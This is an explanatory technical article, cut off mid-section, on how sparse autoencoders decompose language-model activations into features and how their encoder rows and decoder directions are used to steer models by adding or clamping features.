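# Sparse autoencoder features as steering handles: encoder, decoder direction and feature identity across layers

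## Activation vectors, directions and learned dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. A language model represents each word or word fragment it processes as a long list of numbers that people can't interpret directly. The SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned inventory. Each feature has one part that detects it and another part, a direction, that goes into the sum. Researchers can also add this direction to the model's activity during a run to change what the model writes, which is known as steering. In the best-known example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Raising the feature's value made the model more likely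 to write about the bridge.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens. Most tokens are common words, pieces of rarer words or punctuation marks, but a token can be less than a character. For example, the small model that Anthropic researchers analyzed in 2023 splits the Arabic letter ث into two tokens. The model then looks up each token's embedding, which is its starting vector (a list of numbers).

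A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately, using many units called neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. After the last layer, a final step turns the current token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

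Neither part of a layer replaces the vector. Both add to it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream is the running vector for each token, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation vector. Here h(l) is the activation vector as it enters layer l (in the usual design, the MLP works on the vector after attention has added its output). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it by a linear projection and adds its result back. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, and whatever a layer has added stays until a later layer cancels it. Steering depends on this structure, because a researcher can add a vector to the stream as a layer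 does, and all the later layers then work on the altered sum.

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, but this is small compared with the number of neurons that use it. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred neurons per dimension have added their output to the stream, and the remaining layers have just as many neurons that take input from it.

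### Dot product, norm and cosine similarity

Three operations on vectors do most of the work from here on. Take a = (3, 4) and b = (2, 1).

- The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results: a · b = 3×2 + 4×1 = 10.
- The norm is a vector's length, the square root of its dot product with itself. For a it is √(9 + 16) = 5, and for b it is √5, about 2.24.
- Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both norms: 10 / (5 × 2.24), about 0.89. It runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (at right angles, or orthogonal) to 1 (same direction).

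Doubling b doubles the dot product to 20 but leaves the cosine at 0.89, because the dot product depends on the vectors' lengths and the angle between them, and the cosine depends only on the angle. Describing a vector by its direction means ignoring its length, usually by scaling the vector to norm 1.

A space of n dimensions holds only n directions that are exactly orthogonal to one another, but when n is large it holds vastly more that are nearly orthogonal. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.016 in magnitude, so a low cosine can easily arise by chance. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, recount that one line of work took near-orthogonality between concept vectors as a sign of meaningful structure, until other researchers observed that random vectors are nearly orthogonal too.

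### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space, and the concept's strength as the distance along that direction. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". This is the expected result if one direction represents gender and another represents royalty. Under the hypothesis, if two concepts with directions a₁ and a₂ are present at strengths z₁ and z₂, the activation vector contains z₁a₁ + z₂a₂.

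Only this last step has to be linear. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress that the concepts themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. A model may need many layers to detect that a remark is sarcastic and still store the result as a direction. They expect linear storage because most of a network's computation consists of linear maps, and the next layer can pick out a direction in one step.

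The idea that models represent concepts as directions is still a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is mixed. Lee and colleagues report that one well-known set of word embeddings scored 75% on the original analogy tests but under 30% on a larger benchmark. The strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept is a direction, has clear counterexamples. Researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle inside GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and numbers arranged along a spiral in models doing two-digit addition. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a 2026 analysis of steering failures, concludes that the strong version is almost certainly false for transformers, but accepts that directions approximate some concepts well over a useful range.

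The weak version, that some concepts are directions, has the opposite problem: no failure can refute it, because any concept that fails can be excluded from the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify the model, the location in the model, the concept and the dataset, and to say whether the concept can only be read from the activation vector or whether the model also uses it. Their best illustration is a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained on its activation vectors were only 62–75% accurate at distinguishing black stones from white. The first team to study the model had chosen the wrong concept, as classifiers trained to distinguish the current player's stones from the opponent's reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the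 linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses.

### More directions than dimensions

A model that writes fluently about most subjects presumably needs far more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions. Under the superposition hypothesis, the network represents these concepts as almost-orthogonal directions, with some interference between them. The interference is tolerable because most concepts are absent from most texts, so few are active at once.

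In the toy-model experiments, Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five inputs of differing importance into two numbers and then recover all five. When the inputs were usually active, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the inputs were rarely active, it stored more than two, at angles that overlapped. This happened only if the recovery step ended in a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

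An example with five directions spread evenly around a circle shows why the ReLU matters. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31. When one concept is active at strength 1, the reading along a neighbour's direction is 0.31, even though the neighbour's concept is absent. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading before the ReLU removes this false reading, but also lowers the true concept's reading from 1 to 0.69. If both neighbours of an absent concept are active at once, the false reading is 0.62 and the subtraction no longer removes it, which is why it is so important that concepts are rarely active.

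The toy result shows that networks can do this, though its authors considered it very unclear what carries over to real language models. Later theory has at least established that there is enough room. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that a layer can store m concepts, of which at most k are active at once, in on the order of k² log m dimensions if a dot product must recover each concept to within a fixed error. For fixed k, the number of concepts can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Something close to k² dimensions is also necessary. More complex nonlinear recovery would need only about k log(m/k) dimensions, but adding a constant and a nonlinear function to the dot product, as an SAE's encoder does, does not help much. These results do not show that a trained model uses all of this capacity.

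The same work distinguishes the vector that stores a concept from the vector that reads it. Suppose "cat" has the storage direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), which are far from orthogonal. A text with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 1 gives the vector (2.6, 0.8). Its dot product with the storage direction for "cat" is 2.6, which is too high because "happy" contributes 0.6. Its dot product with (1, −0.75) is exactly 2, because that vector is orthogonal to the storage direction for "happy". For clean reading, Garg and colleagues require each reading vector to be nearly orthogonal to the *other* concepts' storage vectors, but the storage vectors may overlap considerably with one another.

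Overlap also interferes with steering. Researchers often derive a steering vector by comparing texts that show a concept with texts that don't. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that the resulting direction may include other concepts that happened to occur in the same texts.

### Why single neurons seemed the wrong unit

Neurons are poor candidates for an inventory of meaningful parts because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons in *Towards Monosemanticity*. One of its neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. It is hard to infer much about the text from this neuron's activity, and altering the neuron would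 disturb all four responses together. They also looked for Arabic script in the twenty examples that activated each neuron most strongly, and found only one neuron with any, in a single example. Their SAE, trained on the same neurons' activity, did find a feature for Arabic script.

Superposition would explain the mixing, but it isn't the only possible cause. Bricken and colleagues give a small counterexample in which a model has one on-off neuron and receives four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for one context, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training to predict the next token therefore favors the mixed neuron even without superposition. This result persuaded Bricken and colleagues to stop trying to build models with clean neurons and to look for better units in trained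 models instead. Later work has disputed their judgment about neurons.

If you rotated the whole residual stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or adds to it, the model would behave identically, but its activation vectors would have different coordinates. So there is no reason for any single coordinate to mean anything by itself.

### Dictionary learning

If the meaningful directions don't line up with neurons or coordinates, researchers have to find them from data. Their method comes from vision research. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field conjectured that any natural image can be represented by a small number of descriptors out of a large set. They wrote each image patch as a weighted sum of learned patterns and jointly minimised the squared error of the rebuilt patch and a penalty on spreading activity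 over many patterns. Trained on 16-by-16-pixel patches of landscape photographs, the procedure produced small oriented edges much like those that cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to. Principal component analysis, the standard way of finding the main directions in data, had not produced such edges. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) developed the case in which there are more patterns than input dimensions, as there are in superposition.

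Applied to a language model, the aim is

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where x is an activation vector, b a constant vector, dᵢ the decoder direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) its feature activation, a number that must be zero for nearly every i. The full set of features is a dictionary. In an SAE the feature activations come from the encoder, a learned linear map followed by a ReLU, and whatever part of x the sum fails to rebuild is the reconstruction error. (Many papers use "feature" for the human notion as well as for the learned unit. "Concept" is the safer word for the notion, since the two may fail to match.)

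In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on residual streams of 512 and 1,024 dimensions. A year later, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of up to about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. The reconstructions from these features accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

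A good fit does not establish that the model itself works with these directions. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models are composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), the newest attempt at a test, proves that if activation vectors are sparse sums of fixed directions, in sufficiently varied combinations, then any smaller dictionary that describes them exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many entries. The paper gives the example of someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and coins one word for the pair. The word is useful when the two appear together, but describing a tree alone then takes two words.

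If the hypothesis is right, small dictionaries should learn the most common true directions first, and larger ones should keep them. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on two text-embedding models and found that about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 reappeared in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Between 26% and 59% also recurred across dictionaries trained on different kinds of text, compared with at most 15% for principal components. These results are encouraging for the hypothesis, and better than expected given the reputation of SAE features for being unstable. But the models produce embeddings rather than text, and a feature can recur reliably even if the model doesn't use it.

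The Golden Gate Bridge feature is number 31,164,353 in the largest of the Claude dictionaries. Anyone who wants to steer with it needs to know what value the encoder gives it on a particular token, what that value measures, and how adding the feature's decoder direction affects the rest of the model's computation. They also need to know what, if anything, index 31,164,353 refers to in a dictionary trained at another layer, because the order of features within a dictionary is arbitrary, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

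## How the encoder computes a feature activation

For an activation vector x, the encoder computes the activation of feature i as

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where wᵢ is the feature's encoder row and bᵢ is its encoder bias. Every feature in the dictionary has its own row and bias, so the Golden Gate Bridge feature depends on row 31,164,353 and the bias that goes with it. The calculation has three steps.

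1. **Projection.** The dot product wᵢ · x measures how far x extends along the encoder row.
2. **Bias.** Adding bᵢ shifts the result by a constant. The sum is the feature's pre-activation.
3. **Cut at zero.** The ReLU turns a negative pre-activation into zero. If the bias is −0.5, the dot product has to exceed 0.5 before the feature is active at all.

### An example in two dimensions

Take the earlier "cat" and "happy" directions, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), as the decoder directions of a two-feature dictionary. The encoder rows are w₁ = (1, −0.75) and w₂ = (0, 1.25), and both biases are −0.5. A text with "cat" at strength 2 and no "happy" gives x = (2, 0). The encoder then computes:

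- "cat": w₁ · x = 2, and 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the activation is 1.5.
- "happy": w₂ · x = 0, and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the activation is 0.

If the encoder rows were the same as the decoder directions, the "cat" feature would still get 1.5. But the dot product of x with d₂ is 1.2, so "happy" would get 0.7. This false detection would come only from the overlap between the two decoder directions, whose cosine is 0.6. The actual rows avoid it because w₂ is orthogonal to d₁, and w₁ is orthogonal to d₂.

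The bias removes weak matches. With "cat" at strength 0.4, the dot product is 0.4 and the activation is 0. The encoder can't distinguish a faint trace of the concept from interference that produces the same dot product, so it discards both. The bias also lowers the activation when the concept is truly present. With "cat" at strength 2, the activation is only 1.5, and the reconstruction is (1.5, 0) instead of (2, 0).

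Two features in two dimensions are an easy case. Suppose the model also stores a third concept, "wet", along (0, −1). No row except zero is orthogonal to both "happy" and "wet", so the "cat" row must respond to at least one of them. "Wet" at strength 0.6 gives w₁ · x = 0.45, which the bias removes. "Wet" at strength 2 gives 1.5, which leaves the "cat" feature with an activation of 1 after the bias, even though the text has no cat in it. The plain row (1, 0) would have avoided this particular mistake. So the best encoder row for a concept depends on which other concepts the model stores and how often they occur.

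### The training loss

Training finds the rows, biases and decoder directions together. In the 2023 version by Bricken and colleagues, the SAE computes

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

and training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Here Wₑ holds the encoder rows, W_d holds the decoder directions as columns, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant λ. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The aim is to limit the number of active features, known as L0. Ordinary gradient-based training can't minimise L0 directly because it doesn't change smoothly as the weights change, so the loss uses the L1 penalty as a substitute.

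The vector b_d appears twice. The SAE subtracts it before encoding, as a pre-encoder bias, and adds it back after decoding, so the features only have to describe how x differs from a typical activation vector. Bricken and colleagues added the subtraction because their SAEs failed on toy problems without it. It doesn't make the encoder more powerful, since

wᵢ · (x − b_d) + bᵢ = wᵢ · x + (bᵢ − wᵢ · b_d)

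and the part in brackets is just another constant. Templeton and colleagues left it out in 2024. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for a set of SAEs from Google DeepMind, trained with the subtraction and then folded it into the encoder bias. Anyone who loads an SAE needs to know which convention it follows, because leaving out a subtraction that the encoder expects changes every pre-activation.

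The L1 penalty also has a loophole. If you halve a feature's encoder row and bias and double its decoder direction, the reconstruction stays the same but the feature's penalty halves. Training could exploit this indefinitely without making the activations any sparser. Bricken and colleagues closed the loophole by holding every decoder direction at norm 1. Templeton and colleagues let the norms vary and weighted the penalty by them instead:

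‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

Halving fᵢ while doubling dᵢ now leaves the penalty unchanged.

In both versions, a feature's activation can end up at zero on every input. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it was never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in their Claude dictionary of 1 million features, compared with about 65% in their largest, which had 34 million. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) attributes dead features to the L1 penalty, which makes features inactive before they learn a useful direction.

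### What sets the unit of a feature activation

When a decoder direction dᵢ has norm 1, the feature activation fᵢ is the length of the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction. When decoder norms vary, that length is fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, so Templeton and colleagues use this product as the feature activation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes building this scaling into the weights after training by multiplying each encoder row and bias by the norm of the feature's decoder direction, then dividing the decoder direction by its norm. A feature with fᵢ = 1.5 and a decoder norm of 4 becomes one with an activation of 6 and a decoder norm of 1, and the reconstruction doesn't change.

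The unit also depends on how the researchers scaled the activation vectors. Templeton and colleagues multiplied all of Claude's vectors by one constant, chosen so that the average squared norm equalled the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, a typical vector would then have a norm of about 64, and a feature with an activation of 6.4 would contribute a vector a tenth as long. McDougall and colleagues scaled to an average squared norm of 1 for training, so a contribution of the same relative size would have an activation of 0.1. They then rescaled the finished SAEs to work on the model's unscaled vectors. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) instead scales each vector separately to norm 1, which discards any information in its length.

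These choices matter because the norms of raw activation vectors can differ by several orders of magnitude between places in the same model, as McDougall and colleagues note. A feature activation of 5 could be very large at one layer and negligible at another. The number is only informative when compared with the typical norm at that layer or with the feature's own activations on other texts.

### Why encoder rows differ from decoder directions

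Many autoencoders with a single hidden layer use the same weights for encoding and decoding, which halves the number of weights to learn. Bricken and colleagues left the two sets of weights untied and found that they differed after training. Their clearest example is a dictionary with three features for different kinds of base64 text, which is binary data written as ordinary characters. The three features had similar decoder directions. Their encoder rows were also similar but at wider angles to each other, which helps distinguish the three kinds of text. The two-dimensional example exaggerates this geometry, with a cosine of 0.6 between the decoder directions and −0.6 between the encoder rows.

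In a comment published with Bricken and colleagues' paper, Neel Nanda reported replicating their work on another one-layer model. The median cosine between a feature's encoder row and its own decoder direction was only 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, compared with 0.8 for both features in the example. In Nanda's explanation, the encoder row has to avoid interference from similar features, while the decoder direction only has to match the model's own direction for the feature. The reading and storage vectors of Garg and colleagues differ in much the same way. This difference is also why steering normally adds the decoder direction and not the encoder row.

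Avoiding interference may not explain the whole gap, though. Anthropic later found that almost every feature in its 2023 SAEs had similar encoder weights on the same few neurons, which were weakly active across the whole dataset. Subtracting b_d gave these neurons a steady nonzero value, so encoder weights of the opposite sign lowered the pre-activation by a steady amount, in effect acting as a second bias. Those weights would lower the encoder row's cosine with the decoder direction without helping to distinguish one feature from another.

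In Nanda's replication, more than half of the features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare features had almost the same encoder row, though their decoder directions differed, and on one input 95% of them were active at once. Anthropic's explanation is that training never found a useful decoder direction for these features and then pushed the rest of their encoder weights towards zero.

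More recent SAEs often start with matching encoder and decoder weights, which can then diverge during training. Gao and colleagues initialized each encoder row to its decoder direction and found that this helped prevent dead features. McDougall and colleagues do the same.

### One step in place of many

The encoder is a shortcut. In sparse coding, the older method from vision research, a computer searches separately for the best feature activations for every input. With the decoder directions fixed, it looks for the non-negative activations that minimise the same squared error plus L1 penalty. A standard way to do this is to repeat the following round:

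1. Rebuild x from the current activations and find the reconstruction error.
2. Take the dot product of the error with each decoder direction, and add it to that feature's activation.
3. Subtract a constant from every activation and set any negative result to zero.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the SAE encoder as a network that predicts the result of these repeated steps in a single pass. Replacing a separate search for each input with a learned function is called amortised inference.

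The two-dimensional example, again with x = (2, 0), shows what the shortcut involves. The search uses λ = 1, subtracts 0.5 per round, and starts with all activations at zero. The first round gives 1.5 for "cat" and 0.7 for "happy", exactly what the encoder gave when its rows equalled the decoder directions. These activations rebuild x as (1.92, 0.56), which is too high in the second coordinate, so the error has a dot product of −0.4 with the "happy" direction. After the second round, "happy" is back at zero. By the fifth round, the activations have settled at 1.5 and 0. The encoder with tilted rows gets this answer in one step because the tilt already corrects for the overlap.

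The encoder can't match the full search for every input. For a text with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 1, x is (2.6, 0.8), and the encoder gives activations of 1.5 and 0.5. The full search gives about 1.69 and 0.69, which lowers the loss from 2.80 to 2.69. When two overlapping features are active together, the best activations are each less than 0.5 below the true strengths, but the encoder subtracts 0.5 from each active feature whether one is active or both. The encoder's shortfall relative to the best sparse solution is called the amortisation gap.

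*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the gap can't be zero for this kind of encoder when there are more concepts than dimensions and two or more can be active at once. The proof covers cases where exact recovery is possible in principle. If an encoder uses a linear map to compute a million pre-activations from 4,096 numbers, the pre-activations can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. Applying a simple function to each one separately can't recover every sparse combination correctly. Better training can shrink the gap but not remove it. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) similarly states that the gap is zero only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough.

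The proof doesn't establish how large the gap is in a real model. O'Neill and colleagues compared three methods on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, each with 16,896 features:

- An ordinary SAE left a normalised squared error of 0.061, with about 36 active features per token.
- An SAE with an extra hidden layer in its encoder left 0.055, with about 31.
- An iterative sparse coding method left 0.070, with about 19 after they discarded tiny values.

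They also had GPT-4o write a description for each of 500 features per method, then use it to predict which texts would activate the feature. The median score was about 0.6 for the ordinary SAE and for sparse coding, and 0.83 for the SAE with the deeper encoder. It isn't clear that more accurate inference caused this substantial improvement, since sparse coding should have benefited too. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they trained sparse coding poorly, and say the deeper encoder's advantage needs investigation. The deeper encoder also left twice as many dead features, 22% against 11%.

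*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied dictionaries in which each feature uses only a few coordinates. With seven coordinates per feature, the trained encoder and a greedy search chose sets of active features that overlapped by about 82%. Recomputing the strengths of the chosen features lowered the relative error by 0.024 but took 2.6 times as much compute. For an ordinary dense dictionary, the search was about 11,000 times slower than the encoder, so researchers seem unlikely to use it on billions of tokens.

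*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known concepts. The SAEs' activations had correlations of only 0.2–0.5 with the true activations, even where iterative methods recovered the true activations almost perfectly. Replacing the encoder with an iterative search while keeping the SAE's dictionary of decoder directions didn't close the gap, because the directions themselves were wrong. The encoder may have contributed to those errors, since the SAE learned the directions from activations that its encoder produced. A better encoder added after training can't correct the decoder directions, and steering depends on those directions being right.

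One reason to keep the encoder weak, raised by Bricken and colleagues, is that a powerful search might recover features that the language model itself can't detect. Exact sparse recovery is computationally intractable in general, so the model isn't doing it. A linear map followed by a ReLU is close to what an MLP layer does, so the model could plausibly detect any feature that the encoder can. O'Neill and colleagues think this is too restrictive, because the activation vectors are the product of many rounds of attention and MLP computation. But that computation happened in earlier layers, and it doesn't show that later layers can detect a concept in the result. The GPT-2 experiment doesn't test whether they can, because a feature can be easy to describe even if the model doesn't use it.

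### Shrinkage

The loss of strength in the example, from 2 to 1.5, is a systematic effect of the L1 penalty. Suppose one feature with a norm-1 decoder direction has to rebuild a vector of length z along that direction. The loss is

(z − f)² + λf

which is smallest at f = z − λ/2 (or at 0, if z is less than λ/2). With λ = 1, the best activation for a true strength of 2 is 1.5, and for a true strength of 1 it is 0.5. The SAE could have rebuilt the vector perfectly, but the loss rewards it for giving up some accuracy in exchange for a smaller penalty. This is shrinkage.

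Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measured shrinkage by finding what rescaling of an SAE's reconstructions would minimise the squared error. Ordinary SAEs' reconstructions were consistently too small, and more so at higher λ.

One possible remedy is to change the penalty. Anthropic tried a penalty based on the tanh function, which pushes barely active features towards zero about as hard as L1 does but levels off for strongly active ones. SAEs trained with it achieved a better trade-off between sparsity and preserving the language model's performance, but their features were much harder to interpret, and some were active on more than 10% of tokens. In its February 2024 update, Anthropic set the idea aside and was more enthusiastic about Wright and Sharkey's proposal to fine-tune some of the SAE's weights without any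 sparsity penalty after the main training.

### Separating presence from strength

The ReLU encoder uses one number to represent both whether a feature is present and how strong it is. Lowering the bias reduces false detections but also reduces the strength of true ones. Three newer designs represent presence and strength separately.

**Gated SAEs** compute two pre-activations for each feature. The feature is active if the first, the gate, is positive, and the second sets its strength. Both use the same encoder direction, but with different scales and biases. In the example, the "cat" feature could have a gate bias of −0.5 and a strength bias of 0. "Cat" at strength 0.4 would still get an activation of 0, but "cat" at strength 2 would now get the full 2. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer reduces the strengths. Training needs an extra loss term to train the gate to select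 useful features, and each training step takes about 50% more computation.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that Gated SAEs removed the shrinkage and typically needed half as many active features for a comparable reconstruction. To see how much of the improvement came from fixing shrinkage, they froze the encoder and decoder directions of an ordinary SAE and trained only new scales and biases for the activations. This removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the improvement, so the L1 penalty had evidently distorted the learned directions too. Distorted directions matter more for steering than understated activations do, because rescaling can't correct a direction.

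JumpReLU SAEs give each feature a threshold θ, leaving pre-activations above θ unchanged and setting those below it to zero. Gated SAEs that share encoder directions are mathematically equivalent to JumpReLU encoders. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) instead trained the threshold directly and replaced the L1 penalty with a penalty on the number of active features. In the one-feature case, including a feature with pre-activation z removes z² of squared error and adds a penalty of λ, so it lowers the loss only when z exceeds √λ. With λ = 0.25, the threshold would be 0.5.

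A tiny change in the threshold usually has no effect on a given token because no pre-activation crosses it, so training gets no signal about which way to move the threshold. Across many tokens, however, a few pre-activations do cross, so the change has an average effect. The *Jumping Ahead* method estimates this effect from the pre-activations within a narrow window around the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, the resulting SAEs reconstructed activation vectors better than Gated SAEs at the same sparsity, and at least as well as TopK SAEs.

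A threshold doesn't correct for an encoder row that points in a poor direction. If the encoder rows in the example equalled the decoder directions, the "happy" feature would have a pre-activation of 1.2 on the text that is only about a cat. With a threshold of 0.5, the feature would still activate at the full 1.2.

**TopK SAEs** keep the k largest pre-activations on each token and set the rest to zero. Because this enforces sparsity directly, Gao and colleagues trained them on squared error alone, without a penalty that would cause shrinkage. With k = 1, even the badly aimed rows would give the right answer for x = (2, 0), since 2 is larger than 1.2, but a text with both concepts would lose one of them.

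With TopK, whether a feature is active also depends on the pre-activations of the other features, so a feature with the same pre-activation on two tokens may be active on one and not on the other. Monitoring a single feature therefore requires computing all the others first. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) avoids this for a TopK SAE trained on GPT-4o with k = 64. After training, the researchers replaced TopK with a JumpReLU that had one threshold for all features, set so that an average of 64 features were active per token. They could then compute each feature's activation independently.

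JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have a weakness similar to that of the tanh penalty. They tend to have more features that are active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do, and these features are generally less interpretable. These are rare, however, making up less than 0.06% of a JumpReLU dictionary of 131,000 features. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe combines the approaches, using a JumpReLU encoder with a tanh penalty weighted by decoder norm.

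### Encoders in the open suites

Most researchers don't train their own SAEs. They download them from public collections, which have largely moved away from the plain ReLU encoder.

Google DeepMind (2024) used JumpReLU for Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Its successor (Google DeepMind, 2025) also uses JumpReLU and covers five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained these newer SAEs towards a target of 10 to 150 active features per token and penalised features that were active too often. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) uses a modified TopK encoder for 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, with about 32,000 or 128,000 features each. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, in versions with 50 or 100 active features per token.

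The suites also differ in which version of a model they cover. Llama Scope's SAEs come from the base model, before any training to follow instructions, as do Qwen-Scope's for six of its seven models. Someone steering a chatbot may prefer SAEs fitted to the chatbot's activation vectors, because an encoder's biases and thresholds depend on its training data. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs fine-tuned on the chat models' responses, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains SAEs directly on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models.

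## What the decoder direction is and how it is used to steer

The decoder direction of feature i, dᵢ, is the vector that the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction, scaled by the feature's activation. The encoder row, wᵢ, is used only to detect the feature and is not added to the reconstruction. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) call the encoder row the "detector" direction and the decoder direction the "writer" direction.

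A feature's encoder row and decoder direction both have the same dimension as the residual stream, so a researcher could add either one to an activation vector. Steering normally uses the decoder direction, because the encoder row also reflects the need to avoid interference. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the decoder direction as the feature's representation, since the decoder has to generate the activation vector while the encoder only has to discriminate.

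### Adding and clamping

Additive steering adds a fixed multiple of the decoder direction to the activation vector while the model runs:

x' = x + αdᵢ

The steering coefficient α sets how strong the steering is, and the model's weights stay the same. This method doesn't need the encoder. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) compute the vector once, store it, and add it during each run without running the SAE.

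Clamping sets the feature activation to a chosen value c, whatever the encoder computed. To see what this does to the activation vector, write x as the reconstruction plus the reconstruction error e:

x = b + Σⱼ fⱼ(x)dⱼ + e

Now replace fᵢ(x) with c and leave every other term alone, including e. The only difference between the new vector and the old one is that feature i contributes cdᵢ where it used to contribute fᵢ(x)dᵢ. So

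x' = x + (c − fᵢ(x))dᵢ

Clamping is therefore additive steering with a coefficient that changes from token to token. When the feature is inactive, fᵢ(x) = 0 and the formula becomes x' = x + cdᵢ, which is additive steering with α = c. The two methods differ only on tokens where the feature is active. The table shows the feature's total contribution, in multiples of dᵢ, for a token where it is inactive and a token where its activation is 3.

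| Intervention | Feature inactive | Activation of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 |
| Add 10dᵢ | 10 | 13 |
| Clamp to 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Add −3dᵢ | −3 | 0 |
| Clamp to 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show two ways to suppress a concept. Clamping the feature to zero changes only the tokens where it is active, whereas adding a negative multiple of its decoder direction also changes the tokens where it is inactive, which are nearly all tokens.

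For strong positive steering, clamping and additive steering differ little. On ordinary text, fᵢ(x) lies between zero and the feature's highest observed activation, so if c is ten times that maximum, clamping adds between nine and ten times the maximum. If c is only twice the maximum, clamping adds between one and two times the maximum, and the difference from additive steering can be large. Steering at one layer affects the encoder's value at that layer only through the text the model goes on to write.

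Clamping a feature to c fixes how much the feature writes, but the encoder won't necessarily output c when run again on the steered vector. In the two-dimensional example, clamping "cat" to 5 at x = (0, 0) gives the steered vector (5, 0). The encoder then subtracts its bias and outputs 5 − 0.5 = 4.5.

Shrinkage causes a related problem when researchers clamp a feature to zero. For a text with "cat" at strength 2, x is (2, 0), the feature activation is 1.5 and the reconstruction error is (0.5, 0). Clamping the activation to zero removes 1.5 but leaves (0.5, 0), a quarter of the concept, because the SAE had left that part in the error.

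### Keeping the reconstruction error

A simpler-looking procedure is to run the SAE, change the feature activation, and pass the altered reconstruction to the next layer. This drops the error:

x' = x + (c − fᵢ(x))dᵢ − e

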